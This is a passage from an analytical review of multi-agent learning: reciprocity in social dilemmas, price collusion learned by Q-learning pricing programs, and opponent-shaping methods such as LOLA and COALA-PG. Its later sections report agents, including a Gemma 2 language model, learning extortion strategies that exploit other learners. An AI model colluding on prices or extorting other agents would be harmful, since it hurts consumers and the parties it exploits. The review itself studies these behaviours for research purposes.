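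This seems to conflict with McAvoy's finding that mixing helps, but the agents in that model stayed together for thousands of rounds per meeting, so a player could retaliate immediately if its partner defected. Son and colleagues assigned new opponents for each interaction, so in a dense network the victim might retaliate against somebody else. An agent with few neighbours is more likely to face the consequences of its own behaviour.

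Letting agents choose their partners had a similar benefit, because it narrowed the range of opponents they faced. But when agents saw only their opponent's last move, telling them who the opponent was reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%, because defectors could find the agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents saw the last five or ten moves, cooperation was above 50% and no longer clearly different from runs without identities.

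Similarly, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that simpler Q-learners learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they give weight to past experience and long-term rewards. One group studying agents on networks found that cooperation emerged only if the neighbours an agent played with overlapped with those it learned from.

### Social dilemmas for neural networks

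Cooperating in most real dilemmas, such as maintaining a shared resource, takes a long series of actions, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it takes only one. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defined a sequential social dilemma as a multi-step game in which policies, rather than single moves, have the payoff structure of a social dilemma.

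In "Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" (2017), Leibo et al. trained independent deep Q-learners on two social dilemma games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and less when they were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt the same prey, and both earn a reward if they are close together at the capture. The agents hunted together more often when the reward for joint captures was larger.

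These experiments showed that self-interested learners can become more or less cooperative depending on the environment. They are weak evidence of reciprocity, because an agent surrounded by apples has little reason to attack, whatever the other agent did before.

More recent tests use a wider range of games. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents on nine sequential social dilemmas with PPO, the policy-gradient method used to train the Generals.io program. Each agent received only its own reward in one setting, and agents shared some or all of their rewards in others. The table gives average returns for five of the games.

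| Game | What cooperation requires | Own reward only | Best result with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up** | Cleaning a river so that apples grow | 0 | 1,780 |
| **Harvest (open)** | Leaving enough apples for more to grow | 67 | 420 |
| **Coins** | Leaving the other player's coins alone | 39 | 164 |
| **Coop Mining** | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 741 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma Arena** | Collecting "cooperate" tokens | 144 | 260 |

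In every game, agents did well only when they shared some of their reward. In Clean Up, they did best when each agent counted every other agent's reward half as much as its own. With full sharing they earned only 970, possibly because it was harder for them to learn which of their actions had helped.

Cooperation that depends on shared rewards, as with the agents of Gemp and colleagues, does not come from standard training. The same is true of the cooperation in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), which trained agents to value one another's welfare without seeing one another's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward and used the same model to estimate how well the others were doing. These agents outperformed ordinary PPO learners in all three games tested, including Clean Up. But the settings with the highest total returns often left one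 agent with almost nothing, so a high total can come with an unfair division of the work.

The poor results with individual rewards are good evidence that standard training often fails in these games. They don't show that gradient learners cannot learn reciprocity, because the games make reciprocity hard to practise. An agent would have to notice who was free-riding, remember it, and have some way to target the free-rider. If it stops cleaning the river to punish one free-rider, it also punishes everyone else.

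A high score on a mixed-motive test doesn't prove that agents reciprocate. Melting Pot is a collection of games in which trained agents meet unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) suggests that solving the games requires an understanding of trust, forgiveness and reciprocity, among other things. Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on Melting Pot that tested their agents in 51 unseen scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that the winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. They also found that the top entries tended to do well where cooperation wasn't needed, and that some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities.

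### Where the reciprocity comes from

One objection to the population models is that their cooperation comes from the make-up of the population rather than from foresight, since no agent in them expects to change what another learns. Wolfe and Plotkin themselves say that varied learning rates cannot create high reciprocity where none exists. Slow learners only preserve some of the reciprocity already in the random starting strategies.

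The objection is correct about the cause, but whether an agent is reciprocal depends on how it behaves, not on what led it to behave that way. An agent that ends at generous tit-for-tat is reciprocal because it cooperates 99.9% of the time after cooperation and about 50% after defection. The average r also rose from about zero to 0.5 during training, so most agents became more reciprocal by following their own gradients, and training did not just preserve a lucky minority. This is a counterexample to the claim that strategic behaviour never emerges from standard training.

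It is a much weaker guide to what developers should expect. A newly created policy network usually gives each action a similar probability in every situation, so its r is close to zero. A population of such networks may therefore lack the strongly reciprocal agents that the models need at the start. A population of deep Q-learners is more likely to include them, because each learner picks whichever action has the higher estimated value. Even a tiny random difference between estimates can give a learner a definite strategy, such as tit-for-tat, before training.

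The make-up of the population matters most when there are only two learners, because no other agent can sustain reciprocity while they drift towards defection. In the exact-gradient model, two identical learners at (0.6, 0.4) both become less cooperative, even though each would earn 0.4 per round instead of 0.25 if both moved to (0.9, 0.4). A learner that anticipated the other's updates could also take into account the benefit of making the other more cooperative.

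## Collusive prices set by independent learning algorithms

Daskalakis illustrates collusion with pricing programs, the best-known case of learners that seem to learn on their own to reward and punish rivals. Researchers have reproduced the programs' high prices many times but disagree about whether the programs really learn to punish a rival that undercuts them.

### The simulated duopoly

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products and set prices simultaneously in every period. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the firms choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. If both firms cared only about the current period, they would charge the one-shot Nash price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) rebuilds the same market and puts that price at about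 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

Each firm uses tabular Q-learning. Its program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms could have charged in the previous period (225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge now. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the firm's total future profit if it charges price a after the price pair s. When the firm has earned a profit π and the market has moved to a new pair s′, the program updates that one entry:

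Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the firm's next price a′. The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment, and the discount factor δ, which sets how much future profit counts, is 0.95. In each period, the program either picks a price at random or charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. The probability of a random price starts at 1, falls to about 67% after 100,000 periods, and is about 2% after a million.

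Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. A session ended when neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took several hundred thousand periods or more. They measured the profit gain, which is 0% at the one-shot equilibrium and 100% at the monopoly outcome. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations and was 85% in the main experiment. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

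Prices were further from the monopoly level than profits were. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so two firms whose prices are two thirds of the way from 1.47 to 1.92 collect about 86% of the extra profit.

### The forced price cut

To find out why neither firm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, then let both firms follow their learned strategies. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the other firm responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. In most sessions, prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods.

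A short price war like this is enough to make the cut unprofitable. At 1.78, each firm earns about 0.323 per period. A firm that drops to 1.62 earns about 0.355 in that period, a gain of 0.032. But if both firms charge 1.54 in the next period, each earns about 0.250, which is 0.073 less than at 1.78. Over all the periods that followed, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the firm's discounted profits by 3–4%.

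Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude. Under the folk theorem, a repeated game can have many equilibria, including ones in which threats sustain high prices. The programs seemed to have found one of these by trial and error.

### High prices without a threat

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating every high price set by an algorithm as collusion, because a program may keep its price high only because it has never learned that undercutting is profitable.

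Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 1, to a customer who will pay up to 2. Each shop can charge 2 or 1.80, and the customer buys from the cheaper one or picks at random if the prices are equal. If both charge 2, each earns 0.50 on average. If both charge 1.80, each earns 0.40 on average. If only one charges 1.80, it earns 0.80.

Two learners without memory could both try 1.80 at the same time and earn 0.40 each, then both try 2 and earn 0.50 each. If they then stop exploring, both will keep charging 2, although either could earn 0.80 by undercutting the other. They cannot punish each other. They make this mistake because their experiments were correlated, so neither has tried 1.80 while the other charged 2.

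Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call such outcomes spurious collusion. They describe Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza's analysis of memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. With little random exploration, the learners can keep alternating between cooperation and defection. When both defect, the estimated value of defecting falls quickly because it is updated more often than the estimated value of cooperating, and cooperation looks better again. With more exploration, the learners settle on defection.

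### Removing memory and patience

One way to test whether high prices come from threats of punishment or from a failure to learn is to make threats impossible. A program without memory cannot punish a price cut, and a program that ignores future profit cannot be deterred by punishment. If prices stay high under these conditions, the cause must be a failure to learn.

In the 2020 experiment, profits mostly passed this test. When the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%, and about 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding the Nash price up to the next available price. Programs without memory also made only modest gains.

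John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found the opposite. Their Q-learners charged well above cost even when they had no memory or considered only current profit. Calvano and colleagues (2023) traced the difference to how the programs explored. Asker's programs started with estimates that were far too high for every price, instead of choosing prices at random, so a price looked attractive until the program had tried it and lowered its estimate. In a market with identical products and a unit cost of 1, memoryless programs that started this way settled on high prices, while programs that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

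High prices also became less common when programs updated their estimates for every price at once, including those they had not charged. But a program needs some knowledge of the market to work out what those other prices would have earned.

The high prices depend on the developer's choices. According to a review of Q-learning duopolies in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), firms can reach shared high prices when they use the same kind of learner and reduce exploration over time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learners with enough random exploration did not collude.

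But firms might not choose that much exploration. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) models two firms that each choose how much their Q-learner explores. He proves that, for a class of social dilemmas, both firms earn more in every equilibrium than they would in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. In his simulations, firms tended to explore more than was best for their joint profit, but not enough to remove the extra profit.

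### An audit of the learned threats

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market, stopped all learning and examined the strategies. They confirmed the main result of the forced-cut test. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of them.

The forced-cut test returns the cheating firm to its old strategy after one period, but a real competitor could cut its price, watch the response and adapt. The audit therefore calculated each firm's best response to its partner's fixed strategy. Switching to it raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both firms were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

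This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which reports that about half of the sessions in its main experiment ended in a Nash equilibrium and that the average firm was within 0.2% of its best possible profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation checked only one departure at a time, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with best responses, which would also cover longer plans. Different training may explain part of the discrepancy. In the audit, the best plan still gained 10.4% on average across five pairs retrained under the original stopping rule, though that is a small sample.

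Some of the audit's other tests provide weaker evidence against a threat. When a firm was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price from about 1.78 to 1.51 in 960 of the pairs. This is a strange response to a move towards higher profits for both firms, but Calvano and colleagues point out that some textbook punishment strategies also respond to price rises. In 89% of pairs, play returned to the same prices from every possible starting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the return after a cut therefore needs no special explanation, but a strategy of punishing briefly and then going back to the earlier prices would produce the same pattern.

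The programs' behaviour with new opponents is stronger evidence against a general understanding of threats. The audit paired each program with a hand-written one that charged a high price until its opponent undercut it, then punished it forever. Within four periods, 77% of the trained programs had undercut the hand-written one, which ended the high price for good. When the researchers matched programs from different pairs, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the Nash and monopoly prices to 13%.

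Calvano and colleagues had found a similar collapse when they paired programs from different sessions and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. High prices thus seem to depend more on a convention specific to each pair than on a skill that either program can use with a new partner.

On balance, the learned response punishes a simple price cut, but it does not stop a competitor that can plan from undercutting the high price. The programs keep charging that price partly because they stopped exploring before they found anything better.

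### What gradient learners do

Tabular Q-learning moves one entry of a table at a time towards an observed result. Unlike gradient descent on a policy, it does not calculate how the firm's expected profit changes with the policy's parameters, so gradient learners may behave differently in the same market.

If a firm's only parameter is its price, gradient learning leads to competition. When both firms start at the monopoly price of 1.92 and follow the gradients of their own profits with a step size of 0.1, their prices fall to about 1.61 in ten steps and come within 0.01 of the Nash price in fewer than 40. Neither firm can make its price depend on what the other did, so neither can learn to threaten the other.

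Low regret does not guarantee competitive prices in every market. Suppose the two shops from the earlier example can charge any price, and always charge the same one: 1.25 in half the rounds, 1.50 in a quarter and 2 in a quarter. Each earns an average of 0.25 per round. Any fixed price would earn less. A price just below 2 would win every sale in a quarter of the rounds, for an average of slightly under 0.25, and a price just below 1.50 or 1.25 would earn about the same. Neither shop has any regret, yet the average price is 1.50, halfway between cost and the monopoly price. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, this requires the two players' choices to be correlated.

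Neural networks that take past prices as inputs can learn to punish a price cut, so they need not end up competing as firms with a single price do. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares tabular Q-learning with three deep methods: deep Q-networks (DQN), PPO, and soft actor-critic, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of its future rewards. The results depended on the market:

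- When firms had limited capacity, every method colluded.
- In a market with differentiated products, like the one in the 2020 study, the deep methods sometimes colluded and sometimes competed.
- When products were identical and the cheapest seller won every customer, one version of PPO reached both competitive and collusive prices. The other methods either always colluded or ended with the two firms charging different prices.

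Methods such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's play, colluded less overall than methods that reuse old experience. The paper attributes this to how the methods explore. A policy that chooses actions at random keeps trying other prices during training, so it may be more likely to learn that undercutting is profitable. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also reports that PPO and DQN agents can reach prices above the competitive level without being told to.

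High prices from PPO don't show whether the agents learned a threat. Kevin Frick's result is more direct evidence. He trained pricing programs with actor-critic methods, in which one part estimates future profit and the other adjusts the policy. According to Calvano and colleagues (2023), these programs learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learners. If their threats pass the tests in the 2026 audit, they would be a clear example of reciprocity from policy-gradient training.

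Deep Q-networks can also reach collusive prices sooner than tabular learners, according to a study by Matthias Hettich cited in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026). Speed matters because a firm that changes its price every few minutes would need years to complete the training used in the 2020 experiment. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but the rematching results suggest that much of what a program learns there would not transfer to a new rival.

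### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied whether pricing software raises prices in real markets, which simulations cannot show. It used data on petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed price histories, but they had no list of which stations used the software.

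The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), list four measures in their summary of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

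Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a stand-in for a decision by the brand's headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised the average station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%.

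Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. This suggests that the software was not merely predicting demand better, since that should have helped a station whether or not its competitors used the software too.

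An early working paper by Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 28% when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing algorithms, and a 2021 draft of the same study put the increase at 38%. The 2021 draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted them. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

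This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, and the delay fits the slow learning in the simulations. But it doesn't show what the programs learned, or whether they learned the behaviour. Developers disclose little about their products. A programmer could have written a rule to match price cuts. The fuel company Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015, before the software was widespread. Staff could also have adjusted the settings during the year before margins rose.

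Competing stations may even have used the same supplier, whose software could coordinate their prices directly. Clark and Ershov describe this possibility and mention more than 20 American lawsuits in which plaintiffs claim that RealPage's software let landlords coordinate rents. In that case, the strategy would come from one program with many customers and would not be evidence of how independent learners behave.

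Similar evidence of high prices comes from online pharmacies and e-commerce marketplaces. Prices can also rise without learned collusion if one firm's software reacts faster than its rivals'. A firm has less reason to cut its price if it expects an immediate response, much as a leader in the quantity-setting market takes its follower's reaction into account.

Researchers would need access to the software to distinguish these explanations. They could then force price cuts and replace the competitors, as in the simulations.

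### Whether the programs count as strategic

Q-learning isn't standard training under the definition used here, because it doesn't follow a policy gradient. A defender of Daskalakis's first caveat could point this out, but the reply is awkward for Daskalakis because the MIT slide on the pricing experiment describes the firms as adjusting their prices "using some standard AI algorithm". Q-learning also shares the feature of standard training that matters for premise 1, which is that each program treats its rival as part of the environment and doesn't account for how the rival will learn.

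The programs show a crude form of reciprocity. They charge high prices while the other firm keeps to the usual price, and lower ones after it undercuts. This contradicts the claim that strategic behaviour never emerges from independent learning. However, the programs also punish a rival for raising its price, and they fail to cooperate with opponents they have not met in training.

An opponent that knows a program's strategy can usually exploit it, earning much more than the program's training partner did. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the programs learned to influence how another agent learns.

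The case is weaker evidence about gradient descent in particular. Gradient learners without memory compete in this market, and PPO sometimes competes even when it has other options. Frick's actor-critic programs are the main reason to think that policy gradient learners can also learn to punish here. Developers should therefore treat collusion between independent learners as a real possibility that depends on the market, the programs' memory and how long they explore.

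## Influencing how another agent learns

The pricing programs learned to respond to a rival's prices, but their training did not reward them for changing what the rival would learn next. Opponent shaping requires crediting an agent for that change. To do this, researchers first built a prediction of the other agent's learning into the update rule. More recent experiments suggest that ordinary training can sometimes produce shaping without this prediction.

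### Predicting the other agent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LOLA. Let V₁ and V₂ be the expected payoffs of two agents with parameters θ₁ and θ₂. A naive agent 1 tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after agent 2 has taken one gradient step of its own:

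Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

If this step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Agent 2's step depends on θ₁, because the best direction for agent 2 depends on how agent 1 plays. Differentiating through that dependence gives the LOLA update, where α is agent 1's own step size:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁]

The first term is the one used in standard training. In the added term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 2's gradient changes with agent 1's parameters, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's parameters change. Together they estimate the reaction term that standard training leaves out, assuming agent 2 reacts for one gradient step. The full derivative also contains (∇₁∇₂V₁)Δθ₂, which Foerster and colleagues drop to focus on how agent 1 shapes agent 2's learning.

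In the two-firm market, the added term for firm 1 is ηq₁. With η = 0.1 and both firms producing 4, firm 1's own gradient is zero but the added term is 0.4, so firm 1 increases its output. It settles at an output of about 4.29 and a profit of 16.5 against a naive rival, compared with a profit of 16 at the Nash equilibrium. With η = 0.5, it reaches the leader's output of 6 and profit of 18.

In matching pennies, the added term for a player with bias x is −ηx, which pulls the player back towards even odds and damps the circling. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agent 2's gradient points towards cooperation only if agent 1 reciprocates strongly enough. The added term rewards agent 1 for turning the gradient that way, so it pushes agent 1 to cooperate more after agent 2 cooperates and less after agent 2 defects.

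### LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Each agent's five parameters set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table gives the average payoff per round for the agent named on the left when the agents were trained with exact gradients.

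| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA learner** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

Whichever rule the opponent uses, an agent does better by switching to LOLA. In a separate set of 50 runs, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When they estimated the gradients from sampled play, the rate fell to 66%. They still averaged −1.17 per round, compared with −1.98 for naive learners.

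These results made LOLA one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat, as *COLA* (2022) notes. But each agent had access to its opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. The result was also limited to tabular policies, which store a separate probability for each situation, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) mentions.

### When both agents expect the other to give way

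LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. In the market, each firm then raises its output because it expects the other to cut back. With η = 0.1, both settle at an output of about 4.14 and earn 15.4 each, less than the 16 they would earn as naive learners. With η = 0.5, they each produce 4.8 and earn 11.5.

Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant" and prove that it can leave both agents worse off whatever the step size. In their example, two people facing opposite directions pedal a tandem. Each finds it easier to pedal forwards, but they lose if their efforts conflict. The losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, and the stable stationary points are those where x + y = 1. LOLA agents overshoot these points, and with a step size of 0.1 they settle where x + y = 4/3. If they share the effort equally, each has a loss of 0.44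 there, compared with 0 where x + y = 1.

The cause is the shaping term, which can be nonzero where both agents' own gradients are zero. Letcher and colleagues compare LOLA with LookAhead, an older method that omits the shaping term but keeps a term that LOLA leaves out. A LookAhead agent accounts for the opponent's next step but doesn't try to change it. LookAhead doesn't move agents away from stationary points, and it converges to stable ones when started nearby, but its agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

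Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) adds the shaping term to LookAhead with a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls when shaping would turn the update against LookAhead's direction, and it approaches zero as the simultaneous gradient does. SOS has the same local convergence guarantee as LookAhead and plays tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA. But it still requires knowledge of how its opponent learns, and it looks only one step ahead.

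### Learning from the opponent's updates

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Christopher Lu and colleagues published in 2022, lets an agent discover from experience how its opponent learns. Each training episode is a long sequence of ordinary games, and the opponent updates its parameters between games. The agent updates its own parameters only at the end of the sequence, to raise its total payoff over all the games. If the opponent's learning rule stays the same, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the opponent's learning is part of the environment.

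Such an agent doesn't follow standard training as defined here, because it no longer treats the other agent's parameters as constants. But the change is small. The optimiser can be an ordinary policy gradient, and only the episode length and the agent's memory have to increase.

Practical learners update from a batch of games played in parallel, which complicates shaping. Suppose a naive opponent learns from 100 games at a time. The shaper cooperates once and loses 1 point in that game, but this makes the opponent's next update slightly more cooperative, so the shaper earns 0.02 more in each of the next 100 games. The total gain is 2, so cooperating was worthwhile. A method that counts only later rewards in the same parallel game compares a gain of 0.02 with the loss of 1.

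In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) derive a policy gradient that credits each action with the later rewards from every game in the batch. Their method, COALA-PG, doesn't need second derivatives or access to the opponent's parameters or learning rule. They show that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game. When they trained the same type of network with each rule, among a mixture of naive learners and other shapers, the COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another and the M-FOS agents defected.

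### Extortion

A shaper that faces only naive learners has no incentive to treat them fairly. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use an extortion strategy, which guarantees that its gains over mutual defection are a fixed multiple of the other player's.

Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 when one player defects against a cooperator. This is the same as giving the other player 2 at a cost of 1. Suppose an extortioner cooperates with probability 0.75 after the other player cooperates and never after a defection. If the other player cooperates in a share x of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 0.75x of them over a long game. Their average payoffs are

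extortioner: 2x − 0.75x = 1.25x

other player: 2 × 0.75x − x = 0.5x

The extortioner gains two and a half times as much as the other player, whatever the other player does. A naive learner, which follows its own gradient, earns more by cooperating more, so it ends up always cooperating and earns 0.5 per round while the extortioner earns 1.25. A stubborn player could instead refuse to cooperate, which would leave both with nothing.

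In the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, shapers trained against naive learners developed policies like this, even when they started out always defecting.

### How mutual extortion turns into cooperation

Two such extortioners do badly against each other at first. Each cooperates only three quarters as often as the other, so over a long game cooperation dies out and both earn 0. But each has adopted a strategy designed to teach the other to cooperate by rewarding it for doing so, and as a result their own gradients now point towards cooperation. If one of them starts to cooperate after 10% of defections, its own payoff rises from 0 to about 0.10 and the other's to about 0.24. If both do, each earns about 0.29.

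Meulemans and colleagues observed this change when they trained extortioners against each other, but the result depended on starting with extortioners. A group made up only of shapers could not escape mutual defection, because no shaper ever saw another one learn during an episode. Groups that also contained naive learners did escape. The naive learners gave the shapers an incentive to extort, and when shapers then met each other, extortion turned into cooperation. Cooperation depended on a mixture of learners, as it did in the populations whose members learned at different speeds.

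The same account explains why two LOLA agents cooperate when each predicts a few of the other's gradient steps, but their payoffs collapse when each predicts many. Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy trained with 20 predicted steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen policy extorted the learner. With so many steps, each LOLA agent optimises against a predicted naive learner that has moved far from the real opponent, so both agents keep trying to extort each other. Adding more of the ordinary gradient, which is based on the opponent's current policy, improved the agents' payoffs.

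### Ordinary training against varied opponents

All these methods either predict the opponent's updates or separate slow shapers from fast naive learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn to cooperate without doing either. The team includes Meulemans, and the experiment grew out of the three-part account above.

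The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs just described. Each was a small recurrent network, a kind of sequence model, and could use the whole history of the current game. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and the rest against a fixed strategy defined by five probabilities of cooperating, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had.

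Weis and colleagues trained one set of agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an ordinary policy-gradient method. As is standard, each agent maximised its own expected return and treated the others as part of the environment. A second set used a new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the course of the game, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and shifts its choices towards actions with higher simulated returns.

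Agents of both kinds learned to cooperate with other learners. The researchers then repeated the training, changing one feature of the set-up at a time. The table summarises the outcomes over ten random seeds.

| Training | Play between learning agents |
|---|---|
| **Varied opponents, not identified** | Cooperation |
| **Varied opponents, identified at the start** | Mutual defection |
| **Only another learning agent** | Mutual defection |

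Varied opponents matter because no single action is best against all of them. Most random strategies hardly reward cooperation, so the best response is to defect, but a minority reciprocate strongly enough to make cooperation the better choice. An agent has to work out from the early rounds which kind it faces and adapt. This is in-context learning, because the agent's behaviour changes during the game while its weights stay the same.

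An agent that is told what kind of opponent it faces does not need to work this out during play. If the opponent is fixed, the agent receives the opponent's five probabilities and can choose its response immediately. If the opponent is another learner, the agent receives a label identifying it as one, and can learn a separate habit of defecting against learners. Those learners then have no adaptation to influence.

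Weis and colleagues also tested the steps of this explanation separately, using PPI:

- They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent and move towards the best response within a game.
- They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by rewarding its cooperation just enough to obtain more.
- They trained two of the resulting extortioners against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and their weight updates then made this cooperation more lasting.

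A2C was less reliable in the last of these tests. The extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The A2C extortioner also earned about 1.25 against its frozen opponent, compared with about 0.9 for PPI, and its irregular play suggested that it had found a complicated weakness in that opponent as well as learning simple extortion.

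Weis and colleagues tuned A2C's settings separately for each experiment and reported the best, so their result is better evidence that A2C can produce cooperation than of how often it will. The version of PPI without varied opponents also used different data for initial training, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of varied opponents.

### Why adaptation within a game is enough

LOLA needs its added term because the opponent learns after the game, and the ordinary gradient doesn't account for that learning. An opponent that learns in context adapts during the game. If agent 1 cooperates in round 10 and agent 2 responds by cooperating more from round 11 onwards, the extra reward is part of the same 100-round return, so agent 1's ordinary gradient accounts for its influence on agent 2.

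The calculation still treats agent 2's weights as constants. Those weights define a fixed rule for adapting to events in the game, much like the program that set its output each month based on the firm's output the month before. Premise 1 still holds for the update, but it no longer rules out every kind of learning.

These agents meet the third definition of strategic behaviour if learning includes what an agent infers during a game, but not if it means only changes to the agent's weights. They choose actions to influence what the other agent infers and does later in the game. Mutual extortion also changes the other agent's weights, but only as a side effect, because their training gives them no credit for it.

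### Whether varied opponents are part of standard training

Each A2C agent follows only the gradient of its own payoff, so the learning rule is standard, as Weis and colleagues also say. The opponents are part of the training environment, and developers who train a single agent also vary its environment to make it more adaptable. On this reading, their experiment is a counterexample to the claim that strategic behaviour doesn't emerge from standard training.

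A defender of Daskalakis could reply that the developer did the strategic thinking by choosing the opponents. When the agents trained only against each other, they defected, as one would expect from the argument about premise 1. The mixture of opponents was also artificial, because rival companies that train agents separately would have no reason to agree that half of their opponents should play random strategies.

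This reply is right that the developer contributed, but the developer supplied less of the strategy than it suggests. The random opponents were not examples of good play, and nobody told the agents to extort, forgive or cooperate. The developer gave the agents a reason to adapt, and they learned the strategies through gradient descent. The result therefore refutes a universal claim about the learning rule, but not the narrower expectation that independent learners trained only against each other will usually defect.

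### Shaping by language-model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one large language model could shape another. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, and each action was a single token, such as "C" or "D". A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive agent updated its parameters with PPO after every episode, while the shaper updated only after the whole trial. The shaper's prompt included a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far. The method adapts M-FOS to language models, using the prompt as the agent's memory.

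The table gives average rewards per round after training. For the last row, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
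| **Prisoner's dilemma, changed payoffs** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

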